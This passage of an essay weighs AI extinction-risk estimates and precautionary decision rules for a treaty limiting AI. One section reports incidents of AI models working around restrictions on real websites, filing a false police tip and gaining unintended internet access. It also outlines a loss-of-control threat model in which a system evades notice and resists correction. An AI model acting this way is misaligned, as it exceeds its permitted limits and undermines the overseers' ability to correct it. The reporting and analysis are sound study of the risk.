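| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The figures for 2100 again fall above and below 5.5 per cent. They are for the deaths of at least 800 million people, a lower bar than extinction.

The word "catastrophe" can mean much less than that. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 272 expert panellists on 24 AI risks. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10 per cent likely to turn catastrophic within five years, but a loss of more than US$100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic (IDM, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, 2026).

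Medians also hide how widely estimates vary. In the institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, which had 169 participants, the median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Among people who gave a non-zero answer, the 5th percentile was one in a million or less and the 95th was 37 per cent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists prominent individuals' estimates of the chance of doom, which range from below 0.01 per cent (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning) to 99.9 per cent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), though these people do not all mean the same thing by doom.

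To test whether discussion would narrow the gap, the institute had 22 people, some worried and some sceptical, spend between 25 and 100 hours each on the question. They could summarise each other's arguments well, but the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) suggests that AI experts at large disagree partly because many of them know machine learning well but have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. That would not explain a disagreement that persists after dozens of hours of study.

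Such wide disagreement is good evidence of deep uncertainty, but weaker evidence that the threat is credible, because people can also disagree widely about a fantasy. Still, the low estimates come mostly from people who have heard the arguments and give the danger a small probability rather than none. By contrast, few informed people would give even a 0.1 per cent chance to all the oxygen on Earth catching fire.

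### What models did in 2026

Shue's test requires an explanation of how the catastrophe would happen, so opinion cannot meet it. In the usual account of loss of control, developers train a system to complete long tasks on its own, and it learns to treat some restrictions as obstacles. The system then becomes capable enough that people cannot reliably notice or stop what it is doing. Finally, it gains the resources to resist correction permanently.

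There are now real examples of the early steps. Anthropic reported in October that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). In most cases, the model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In July, one model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police objected that it took two months for anyone to detect and report this (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). OpenAI disclosed that a research model had gained limited internet access (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026), after which the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

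These incidents make it hard to argue that models will stay within the limits people set. The two-month delay also matters, because the scenario depends on people failing to notice. But Anthropic described the impact as minimal, and OpenAI stopped its training runs, so the later steps did not happen.

Nor do the incidents yield a probability of extinction. If the story has four steps, its probability is

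P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C).

Suppose the incidents prove that step A happens, so its probability is 1. If each of the three later steps has a 50 per cent chance, the probability of the whole sequence is 12.5 per cent. If each has a 5 per cent chance, it is one in 8,000. Both results are compatible with everything Anthropic and OpenAI reported. The companies' accounts also can't include any similar incidents that nobody noticed, so they are a poor basis for estimating even how often step A occurs.

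Misuse is easier to assess by Shue's standard. People understand how epidemics kill and have seen many, and the open question is how much AI would help someone to cause one. The ways great powers go to war are also familiar, though AI's contribution is uncertain. Many forecasters think smaller disasters are more likely than not. In the 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. But some forecasters expected such events to lead governments to impose protections before anything worse happened, so a high chance of a smaller disaster does not necessarily mean a high chance of a larger one.

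### The case against the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against using these probabilities in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They first look, as Knight would have, for a group of similar past cases, and find none for extinction by AI. A probability could also come from a well-tested theory, such as the physics used to predict an asteroid's path, but there is no such theory for this risk. That leaves personal judgement, which they think a government cannot use to justify restricting people who reasonably disagree. Narayanan does not reject forecasting altogether. He is a co-author of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the first report on the institute's panel.

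In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that such a figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted that inside an AI laboratory, 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. People who interpret it as a measured risk, like the failure rate of an aircraft part, misunderstand what the speaker knows.

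The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared experts' and superforecasters' predictions on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Their track records therefore give no reason to prefer the experts' estimate of 3 per cent to the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent.

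Records like these provide very little evidence about rare events anyway. If 38 independent events each have a 1 per cent chance of happening, there is a 68 per cent chance (0.99³⁸) that none of them happens. One would also expect none to happen if each had a one in 10,000 chance, so a forecaster could overstate such risks a hundredfold and, most of the time, no one would be able to tell.

Freitas Groff (2023) used roughly comparable past cases, such as the effects of human intelligence and of corporations, to estimate the chance of extinction from AI by 2070 at between one in 10,000 and one in six. He concluded that the danger is not a case of "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger gets money by promising an immense reward that is almost certainly imaginary. That seems right, since even one in 10,000 is not vanishingly small. But the width of the range supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint.

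In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI systems would improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they far surpassed people, because good ideas tend to get harder to find and progress can stall on whichever input is scarcest. AI now does a growing share of AI research, so part of the feedback loop already exists, but it could still run into these limits. When Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2023, the median answer was that the argument for this kind of intelligence explosion had an "even chance" of being broadly correct. If Thorstad is right, the most sudden kind of loss of control becomes much less plausible, but a slower loss of control and misuse both remain possible.

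Members of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI warned against apocalyptic rhetoric in September 2026. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that, in the same month, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Panel members could object to the tone of the debate and still support precautions, since a warning about rhetoric is not an estimate of the risk. But the disagreement makes it difficult for advocates of a treaty to claim a scientific consensus like the one on the greenhouse effect.

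### Which filters AI passes

| Filter | AI passes if | AI fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Gardiner: realistic outcomes | It is enough that informed people can describe a route to the outcome and take it seriously | A realistic outcome needs a precedent or a tested theory |
| Shue: threshold likelihood | It is enough to understand the early steps and see capabilities growing | People must understand every step as well as they understand the greenhouse effect |
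| De minimis | People may ignore a risk only when they are confident that it is tiny | Advocates must first prove that the risk is above the cut-off |
| Hopster: plausible worst case | The outcome is mass death, and several kinds of evidence point to it | The outcome is extinction, and the evidence is mainly opinion and minor incidents |

The de minimis test is the easiest test for AI to pass, because nearly all published estimates of the risk are far above cut-offs of one in a million or one in a billion. Someone who wants to ignore the danger needs good evidence that it is that small. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument cannot provide that evidence, because estimates too unreliable to show that the risk is high are also too unreliable to show that it is negligible. Their argument can still put the burden of proof back on whoever wants to restrict others.

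Shue's test is hardest to meet for loss of control. Scientists knew how burning coal warms the planet before they could say how much warming to expect, but nobody can trace the steps from a model that evades a website's restrictions to one that humanity can never again correct. On a strict reading of "well understood", extinction through loss of control therefore fails the test, while an AI-assisted epidemic comes much closer to passing. But the strict reading may be wrong for a new technology, because the government would have to wait until the later steps became familiar, and Shue's own experience with the Antarctic ice sheet suggests that this can take too long.

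One advantage of Hopster's approach is that people must say which outcome they are testing. He would consider the mechanism, whether independent lines of evidence agree, the quality of expert consensus, precedents and how prone the system is to surprises. An AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity meets these criteria reasonably well, but extinction from AI has no precedent and no expert consensus behind it. Hopster also recommends planning for the upper end of the realistic range, which for AI would mean a probability of something like 10 per cent or more. The range has to come from evidence, because if every sincere estimate counted, everyone would have to plan for Yampolskiy's 99.9 per cent.

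The lenient readings seem more reasonable for a decision this large, and they are enough to include "AI is dangerous" as a possibility in the worked example. A government that adopts them cannot consistently demand strict proof of disasters that a treaty might cause, such as a war over its enforcement.

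## When precaution carries its own catastrophes

A treaty that limits AI could itself end in disaster, and any rule for avoiding the worst outcome must account for that. Manson made this point by analogy with Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal recommended Christian belief as a sort of insurance against the mere possibility of eternal suffering. Critics replied that God might instead reward people who follow the evidence and severely punish those who believe only to protect themselves. Turner and Hartzell explain that Manson's objection to the catastrophe principle works the same way. Applied to AI, the principle would require a government to limit the technology because it might destroy civilisation, and also not to limit it because a plague might destroy a civilisation that had given up the AI needed to stop the plague.

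Steel points out that ignoring far-fetched dangers helps only if the precaution's own dangers are far-fetched too. If a treaty could credibly lead to war, the precautionary rule still supports both adopting and rejecting it.

*The Limits of Precaution* (Hansson, 1997) tested maximin as a formal version of the precautionary principle and concluded that precaution "has to be applied symmetrically". For an AI treaty, this means guarding against the dangers of the treaty as much as those of AI. Hansson also warned that decisions that are cautious individually can be incautious when combined. For example, several governments might each keep a secret AI programme in case the others cheat, and together produce the race they all wanted to avoid.

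### Sunstein's paralysis argument

Sunstein (2002) made a broader version of the objection in *The Paralyzing Principle*. He criticizes a strong form of the precautionary principle, under which a possible danger to people or nature requires regulation, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He argues that this principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction", because there are risks on every side.

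One of Sunstein's examples is the Clinton administration's plan to cut the limit for arsenic in American drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. In the worst case, the old limit might kill more than 100 people a year. But the new one would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. Spending on that scale can also cause deaths, because it leaves people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. On a low-end estimate of one death for every $7 million spent, the new limit could cause up to 30 deaths. More expensive tap water might also drive people to private wells, which often contain more arsenic. The strong precautionary principle therefore rules out both limits. Sunstein acknowledges that researchers dispute the link between spending and deaths, but anyone applying a principle that requires action on speculative evidence can't ignore the link for that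 reason.

Cass Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They mind losses more than missed gains, fear unfamiliar dangers more than familiar ones, and focus on risks that are easy to imagine. An AI takeover is both unfamiliar and easy to imagine. If a treaty delays a cure that AI would have found, the patients who die in the meantime look like any other patients who die. These habits probably make a treaty look safer than it is, though opponents can be just as selective when they picture a surveillance state and overlook the disasters the treaty was supposed to prevent.

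According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall replies that Sunstein makes two unstated assumptions. One is that any risk triggers the precautionary principle, though most versions require a severe threat. The other is that the dangers of acting and not acting are usually about equal. Steel's review of past cases suggests that they are not. In many supposed examples of excessive precaution, governments had not regulated at all, or had done something mild and easy to reverse, like requiring a warning label on American products containing saccharin. Delay, however, often led to serious and lasting harm.

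This is good evidence that governments tend to act too late, especially when an influential group profits in the short term and the harm is uncertain or far away. It is weaker evidence about an AI treaty, because a worldwide cap on training compute is a much larger intervention than a warning label.

### How a treaty could lead to disaster

Bostrom lists fourteen ways an AI pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. The middle column below shows the most dangerous, with some details added, beside ways similar disasters could happen without a treaty.

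| Disaster | With a treaty | Without a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Great-power war | One country accuses another of cheating and attacks its data centres | Advanced AI raises the stakes between rivals until one of them strikes |
| Reckless development | Work moves to covert programmes and to countries that refuse to join | Developers neglect safety to keep up with competitors |
| Concentrated power | Governments build a control apparatus to enforce the treaty, then use it to rule | Whoever controls the best AI uses it to seize power |
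| Engineered pandemic | The world lacks the AI it needs to respond | AI helps someone to make the disease |

Drafters can't simply reduce all of these risks at once. Without tight global enforcement, AI development would continue in the least cooperative countries and in secret programmes run by parties that cheat. Tight enforcement would leave nowhere to develop advanced AI, so a temporary ban could become permanent, and Bostrom thinks the enforcement regime might eventually lead to global totalitarianism. A national security exemption would make the treaty easier to sign but could push AI work into the military, which has less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses.

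Adding a possible war to the worked example shows how this affects maximin. In the third column below, AI is harmless but the treaty leads to war.

| | AI is benign | AI is dangerous | AI is benign, but a treaty leads to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 40 | 30 | −1,000 |
| No limit | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |

Both options now have a worst outcome of −1,000, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either. A common tie-breaker, comparing the second-worst outcomes, favours "no limit" by 100 to 30. If the war is slightly worse, at −1,100, maximin rules out the treaty.

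Decisions based on expected value change more gradually than those based on maximin. Let p be the chance that AI is dangerous and w the chance of war, the third column. Limiting AI is worth 40 − 10p − 1,040w on average, and not limiting it is worth 100 − 1,100p. A 1 per cent chance of war raises the break-even value of p from about 5.5 per cent to 6.5 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance raises it to about 15 per cent. If the value of war falls from −1,000 to −1,100, the break-even point when w is 1 per cent rises only to 6.6 per cent, whereas under maximin the same change turns a tie into a decision against the treaty.

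A defender of the treaty could object that −1,000 is too low for a war. Even a nuclear war might leave survivors who could rebuild, and if the war were scored at −600, maximin would pick "limit" again. The decision would then depend on comparing two disasters that nobody has experienced. Hansson concluded that precaution is possible only when people can compare outcomes well enough to say which is worst. Most people would say that extinction is worse than a war with survivors, but they may have no clear view on whether extinction is worse than a permanent world dictatorship.

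If a rival's secret programme could defeat the treaty, "limit" has a payoff of −1,000 in the second column as well, so maximin can't favour the treaty however mild the war is.

### The cost of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. Bostrom argues that forgoing superintelligence therefore can't count as the safe option. At that rate, 800 million people die in about 13 years, which equals the death toll in the AI catastrophe that the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about. The comparison is imperfect, because most of the world carries on during those 13 years and AI would not prevent every death. But a treaty that delayed a cure for ageing by decades could result in more deaths than many wars.

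The simplified calculation that made a risk of up to 90 per cent acceptable assumed that success would give people 400 years of life. Bostrom himself uses 1,400 years, assuming that medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. That raises the highest acceptable risk to 97 per cent. Both results depend heavily on a cure for ageing. If success added only 20 years to the 40 that people have left on average, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

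A more realistic model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let p₀ be the risk today, r the rate at which it falls, m₀ the yearly death rate now (1/40) and m₁ the yearly death rate after success (1/1,400). The best time to launch is then

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately if this is negative. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, so that r is about 0.105. If the risk today is 5 per cent, people should launch at once. If it is 20 per cent, they should wait about eight months, and if it is 50 per cent, about nine years. Whenever the model recommends waiting at this rate of progress, it also recommends launching once the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent, because from then on people lose more by dying while they wait than they gain from further safety research.

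Few governments could defend a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone, and many people would reject the gamble for themselves. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. When he adds moderate risk aversion, the recommended delays get longer, but he still finds that long delays make sense only in a fairly narrow range of cases. These models also leave out future generations.

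Besides the lives lost to delay, Bostrom has another reason for wanting any pause to come late. He expects safety research to speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study it directly and use it to help them. A pause of a few months at that stage might reduce the risk more than a much longer one today. In one arrangement he considers, the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle. However, countries could not negotiate and ratify a treaty in those few months, so they would have to agree well in advance on the inspections and the power to pause.

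### Steel's answer: proportionality

Some defenders of precaution try to exclude its side effects from the decision. The philosopher Per Sandin gives the example of a doctor who prescribes antibiotics before surgery. He says this is precautionary with respect to infection, and that the spread of resistant bacteria belongs to a different context. Steel objects that there is no good reason to ignore a plausible and serious harm.

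Others say that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to do good. Steel answers that government regulation is itself an action, so any harm it causes falls under the stronger duty. For AI, this would count against a treaty, because a government that bombs a data centre and starts a war causes harm more directly than one that fails to restrain a private company.

Steel's solution is proportionality, which he divides into consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the version of the precautionary principle that justifies it does not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least burdensome of the consistent precautions. Steel illustrates consistency with the 2003 US invasion of Iraq. If every version of the principle that supports a pre-emptive war would also recommend against it because of the harm the war might do, the principle can't justify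 that war.

Suppose a government adopts a rule to restrict any activity with a credible route to catastrophe. The rule supports limits on AI, but not every way of enforcing them. Air strikes on a nuclear-armed country's data centres have a credible route to nuclear war, so the same rule counts against them. Mutual inspections and trade penalties are much less likely to start a war, so a treaty that relies on them is more likely to satisfy the rule. If several treaties satisfy it and protect people about equally well, the cheapest is the most efficient choice.

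The test applies to inaction too. If the risk of war is enough to rule out a treaty, the risk of war between countries racing to build advanced AI should be enough to rule out an unrestricted race. But Steel's approach does not guarantee that an acceptable treaty exists. It may be that any treaty strong enough to stop a determined country would also be dangerous. In that case, the principle could support measures at home but not a treaty.

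How plausible each disaster is also matters, and this does not clearly favour the treaty. War better meets Shue's requirement for a well-understood mechanism, because there have been many wars but no loss of control of a superintelligence. However, negotiators can reduce the risk of war by changing the treaty, for instance by requiring talks before any penalty or ruling out the use of force. Developers can also make AI safer, but nobody yet knows how to do that reliably for systems much more capable than people. This difference is a better argument for a carefully designed treaty than the claim that only AI is dangerous.

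### Peterson's impossibility theorems

In 2006, the philosopher Martin Peterson made a different objection, that the precautionary principle conflicts with other reasonable rules for making decisions. If he is right, the principle has a problem even when a precaution creates no new dangers.

His first theorem concerns a version of the principle with two clauses. If one option is more likely than another to end in catastrophe, people should reject it. If both are equally likely, neither is ruled out. The theorem combines this version with a rule he calls covariance: other things being equal, the less likely a bad outcome is, the better.

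*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) gives a short proof that they conflict. Suppose a government is comparing two plans for regulating AI, and the world may turn out in three ways. The percentages are only illustrative.

| | 90% likely | 8% likely | 2% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | No catastrophe | A tenth of humanity dies | Extinction |
| Plan Y | No catastrophe | Extinction | A tenth of humanity dies |

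Both plans have a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, so under the clause about equal chances, Plan Y is acceptable. But the only difference between them is that extinction is more likely under Plan Y and the smaller disaster is less likely. Covariance therefore requires choosing Plan X and rejecting Plan Y, so nobody can consistently follow both rules.

Peterson's proof also assumed that people can rank all their options. Stewart drops this assumption and needs only to know which options are acceptable in each choice. He allows for people being unable to compare some options or the likelihoods of some events. He doesn't need the percentages in the table either, as long as the second column is more likely than the third.

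A defender can avoid the objection by dropping the clause about equal chances, as Stewart acknowledges in a footnote. They could then choose between equally risky plans on other grounds, such as how bad each catastrophe would be. Dropping the clause seems a small loss, since it treats the death of a tenth of humanity as no better than extinction. But the remaining clause has a similar fault, because it would reject a plan with an 11 per cent chance of killing a tenth of humanity in favour of one with a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

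Peterson's second theorem uses a more careful version of the principle. People should reject the option more likely to end in catastrophe, but only if the catastrophes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the difference in likelihood is large enough. He shows that this version conflicts with a set of conditions that includes a trade-off rule, under which changing the chance of an ordinary outcome can make up for some change in the chance of a catastrophe.

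### Which assumption should a defender reject?

*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem 2017) makes three objections to the second theorem. One is that the theorem requires people to know all possible outcomes, whereas precaution may matter most when they don't. For example, nobody foresaw that chlorofluorocarbons would damage the ozone layer. Stewart replies that the list of outcomes can be vague and provisional, and doubts that the principle has any interesting use without one. An AI treaty needs at least a rough list, because its drafters have to decide what to limit.

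Boyer-Kassem next objects that the trade-off rule assumes enough ordinary benefit could make up for any outcome, however bad. Defenders of precaution deny this, so it is no surprise that their principle conflicts with the rule.

Finally, Boyer-Kassem thinks Peterson has misstated the principle, because Peterson's version considers only the most likely way that each option could end in catastrophe. He imagines a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant. Suppose one method has a single scenario that kills the team, with a 10 per cent chance, and another has six such scenarios, with a 4 per cent chance each. Under Peterson's version, the team should use the second method because 4 per cent is less than 10 per cent, even though that method's total chance of killing them is 24 per cent. If the six scenarios were described as one, the team should use the first method.

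Stewart's version of the second theorem avoids that problem. It applies only when each option has a single catastrophic outcome, and it counts every scenario that leads to that outcome. It also needs a much weaker trade-off rule, which requires only one pair of options with the same possible outcomes, one of them catastrophic, where it is acceptable to choose the option that is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe.

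Suppose one AI policy has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction and a 10 per cent chance of curing ageing, and another has a 2 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of the cure. If neither happens, life goes on as before. Anyone who thinks that the second policy could be acceptable, and that the extra percentage point of extinction risk is enough to trigger the precautionary principle, has to give up the principle in this form. Dropping the clause about equal chances does not help, because the second theorem does not depend on it. Saying that cures and extinction cannot be compared does not help either, because Stewart does not assume that they can.

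The contradiction follows almost immediately, because the trade-off rule requires at least one exception to a principle that allows none. The theorem therefore does not show that precaution is irrational, since a person who would never accept a significantly higher chance of extinction, whatever the benefit, can consistently reject the trade-off rule. But few governments could take that position, because they would have to give up any benefit, however large, that came with such an increase.

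Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, finds problems with less absolute versions of the principle too. If people may overlook small differences in catastrophic risk, the principle can produce inconsistent preferences. Fifty successive AI models might each add 0.1 per cent to the risk of extinction, and each increase could seem small enough to accept. Together they would add about 5 per cent, which the principle might forbid if compared directly with the starting point. If people instead ignore every risk below some threshold, they can no longer judge policies separately, because many acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one.

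These results do not apply when people can't make even rough comparisons of likelihood, but that exception does little to help defenders of an AI treaty. To call the treaty a precaution, they have to believe that it makes catastrophe less likely, which is such a comparison. If they can't compare likelihoods, they can still use maximin, but maximin no longer favours the treaty once a war is among the possible outcomes.

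Stewart suggests a way to combine trade-offs with precaution. A government would first keep only the options that have the highest expected value under at least one plausible set of probabilities. Among those, it would choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Suppose the chance that AI is dangerous is between 0.1 and 20 per cent, as the minister's advisers thought, and the chance that the treaty leads to war is between zero and 10 per cent. Both options in the worked choice pass the first step. The lowest expected value is −66 for limiting AI and −120 for not limiting it, so the government should join the treaty. If the chance of war could be as high as 20 per cent, the lowest expected value for limiting AI falls to −170 and the government should refuse. The decision changes when the highest plausible chance of war is about 15 per cent, so softening the treaty's enforcement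 terms could matter as much as a better estimate of the danger from AI.

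## Weighing the worst case without looking only at it

A government can give the worst case extra weight without ignoring other outcomes, and Stewart's suggestion is one way to do so. Expected value is a useful benchmark for how cautious a decision rule is. In the original worked example, where a treaty can't lead to war, expected value favours limiting AI once the chance of danger exceeds about 5.5 per cent. Some cautious rules start from the less favourable end of a range of probabilities. Others use a single probability but give bad outcomes more weight than expected value does.

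### Choosing by the least favourable probability

Daniel Ellsberg's best-known example has two urns. The first holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the second holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of red and black. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn when a red ball wins $100, and they still prefer it when a black ball wins instead. No single probability can explain both choices, because if red is less than 50 per cent likely in the second urn, black must be more than 50 per cent likely.

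In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a rule that fits these choices, now usually called maxmin expected utility. It works like the second step of Stewart's method, judging each option by its lowest expected value across the plausible probabilities. If P is the set of plausible values for the chance p that AI is dangerous, the value of option a is

min over p in P of [(1 − p) × u(a, benign) + p × u(a, dangerous)].

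Suppose the government settles on a range from 1 to 20 per cent. Not limiting AI is then worth 89 at 1 per cent and −120 at 20 per cent, while limiting it is worth 39.9 and 38. Under the rule, the government compares the two worst values, −120 and 38, and favours the limit.

This result depends on the top of the range, not the bottom. If the highest plausible chance were 5 per cent, the comparison would be 45 with 39.5 and the government should not limit AI. Supporters of a treaty therefore have a reason to get a single alarming estimate included in the range, and opponents have a reason to keep it out. If the range includes every probability from zero to 100 per cent, the rule becomes maximin.

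Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, objects that such theories treat aversion to ambiguity as a taste without explaining why it is a rational response to not knowing the odds. This is a serious problem for a government. A person may avoid the unknown urn just because they dislike it, but a minister needs a better reason to deny people the benefits of a technology.

A less pessimistic rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of the worst and best results, with weight α on the worst. Applied to the two ends of the range from 1 to 20 per cent, "no limit" is worth 89 − 209α and "limit" is worth 39.9 − 1.9α. Limiting AI is worth more once α is above about 0.24, so a government could give three-quarters of the weight to the optimistic end and still join the treaty. This is because the two options break even at 5.5 per cent, only about a quarter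 of the way up the range. If the government applied the rule directly to the payoffs in the table, without any probabilities, a weight of about 0.055 on the worst outcome would be enough to favour limiting AI.

Nobody has a convincing way to choose α, and giving weight to the best case creates another problem. Nehring imagines a man, Blaise, who doesn't know which of many jealous gods exists, if any. Each religion promises paradise if its own god is real, so unless Blaise is very pessimistic, any one of them looks better than a secular life. But he has no grounds for choosing between them, and if he picks at random from more than 20, his expected value is lower than if he had stayed secular, whether or not a god exists. Similarly, if 25 laboratories each had a different plan for controlling superintelligence and at most one plan could work, each might look worth trying for its best case,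 but a government that couldn't tell them apart would probably back one that fails.

### Counting bad outcomes for more

People can also be cautious when they know the odds. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2019) describes someone choosing between law school and music school. This person values success at 10 in music and 1 in law, and failure in either at 0. The chance of success is 10 per cent in music and 99 per cent in law. Expected value favours music by 1 to 0.99, but Buchak thinks it reasonable to choose law, partly because a person has only one life.

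Her rule is called risk-weighted expected utility. It starts from an option's worst outcome and adds the improvement that a better outcome would bring, multiplied by a function r of the probability of getting it. With two outcomes, the value is

worst + r(1 − p) × (best − worst).

If r leaves probabilities unchanged, the result is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might instead square them. A 10 per cent chance of success then counts as 1 per cent, so music is worth only 0.1 and law is worth 0.98.

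In the worked example, squaring 1 − p makes "limit" worth 30 + 10(1 − p)² and "no limit" worth −1,000 + 1,100(1 − p)². The two are equal when p is about 2.8 per cent, roughly half the break-even probability under expected value.

Greater caution lowers that figure further, but there is a limit to how cautious a reasonable person can be. Buchak rejects maximin as unreasonable because it ignores the chance of things going well. She guesses that the most cautious reasonable person would care about five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half. That corresponds to raising probabilities to a power of about 2.6 and gives a break-even chance of about 2.2 per cent. The adviser who put the chance of disaster at one in a thousand would still oppose the treaty unless the government used a power of about 57.

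Her rule also avoids Peterson's theorems, provided that shifting probability from a bad outcome to a good one always makes an option better. It allows the trade-offs that his version of the precautionary principle ruled out.

Buchak argues that people deciding for someone else should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk unless they know that the person would choose differently. This gives a government reason to be cautious even when many of its citizens might prefer to gamble. A driver who finds that the rear seatbelts are broken should get the passengers' permission before setting off, but he can fix the seatbelts and arrive late without asking. Nobody can ask future people how they feel about risk, so climate policy should assume that they are very cautious.

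This argument is weaker for AI. The victims of climate change will exist under either policy, whereas people who are never born because of extinction cannot complain that someone took risks with their lives. People alive today would bear both the risk from AI and the losses from delaying it. They can state their preferences, and some want to take the gamble. Buchak considers, but does not endorse, the view that a group may take no risk that any member would refuse. That view would favour people who fear AI, but it would also let one person veto a treaty that carried a risk of war.

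### Two reasons for caution

Buchak's *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes disliking unknown odds from disliking bad outcomes. When people can't assign precise probabilities, ambiguity aversion leads them to decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. Risk avoidance leads them to give worse outcomes more weight even when the probabilities are precise. Buchak argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle because it correctly identifies the ethical facts that should matter to the principle's supporters.

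Ambiguity aversion and risk avoidance can lead to different decisions. Suppose new research persuaded all the advisers that the chance of danger was exactly 3 per cent. Ambiguity aversion would no longer apply, and the government should leave AI unlimited, since the expected value is 67 without limits and 39.7 with them. A government that squared probabilities would still choose the limit, by 39.4 to 35. If the case for a treaty depends only on ignorance, a better estimate of the risk could remove it, even if that estimate is frightening. Risk avoidance is a more durable reason, but it requires a probability. A government with only a range of probabilities would also need a rule for choosing which part of the range to use.

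Under all of these rules, unlike maximin, large benefits or small probabilities can weaken the case for a treaty. The table compares the conditions under which "limit" wins when unlimited AI is worth 100 if benign and when it is worth 10,000.

| Rule | Benign AI worth 100 | Benign AI worth 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Any chance of danger | Any chance of danger |
| Expected value | Chance above 5.5% | Chance above 91% |
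| Maxmin expected utility | Top of range above 5.5% | Top of range above 91% |
| Hurwicz, range of 1–20% | Weight on pessimistic end above 0.24 | "Limit" never wins |
| Risk-weighted, squared | Chance above 2.8% | Chance above 69% |

This drawback seems acceptable, since a rule that ignores how much people would give up is hard to defend to them. But anyone who uses these rules to support a treaty has to argue about the benefits of AI as well as its dangers.

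### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Expected value can itself seem to require extreme precaution when a distribution has a fat tail. Adult height has a thin tail, so there are no nine-foot people, but share prices have fat tails. According to *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022), the largest monthly rise in the main US share index between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3 per cent, while a normal distribution with the same average and spread would give an expected maximum of about 16 per cent.

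The economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed how not knowing a distribution's spread can turn thin tails into fat ones. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution, which has thin tails, but people must estimate its spread from a limited number of observations. Once they allow for all the spreads that might be correct, they get a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has fat tails. More data makes the tails thinner, but they remain fat with any finite amount of data.

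Weitzman then assumes that an extra unit of consumption is worth c^−γ to someone who consumes c, where γ measures risk aversion. As c approaches zero, this value grows without limit, and faster than the probabilities in the fat tail shrink. The amount people should give up today for one more guaranteed unit in the future is then infinite. To make this amount finite, he sets a minimum level of consumption that depends on how much society would pay to avoid its own destruction. His "dismal theorem" is that the amount people should give up still grows without limit as society's willingness to pay does.

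Weitzman roughly estimated a 5 per cent chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually cause more than 10°C of warming, and a 1 per cent chance that it would cause more than 20°C. He called these estimates "wildly uncertain" and thought that climate policy might depend more on such extremes than on the discount rate, which economists usually argued about.

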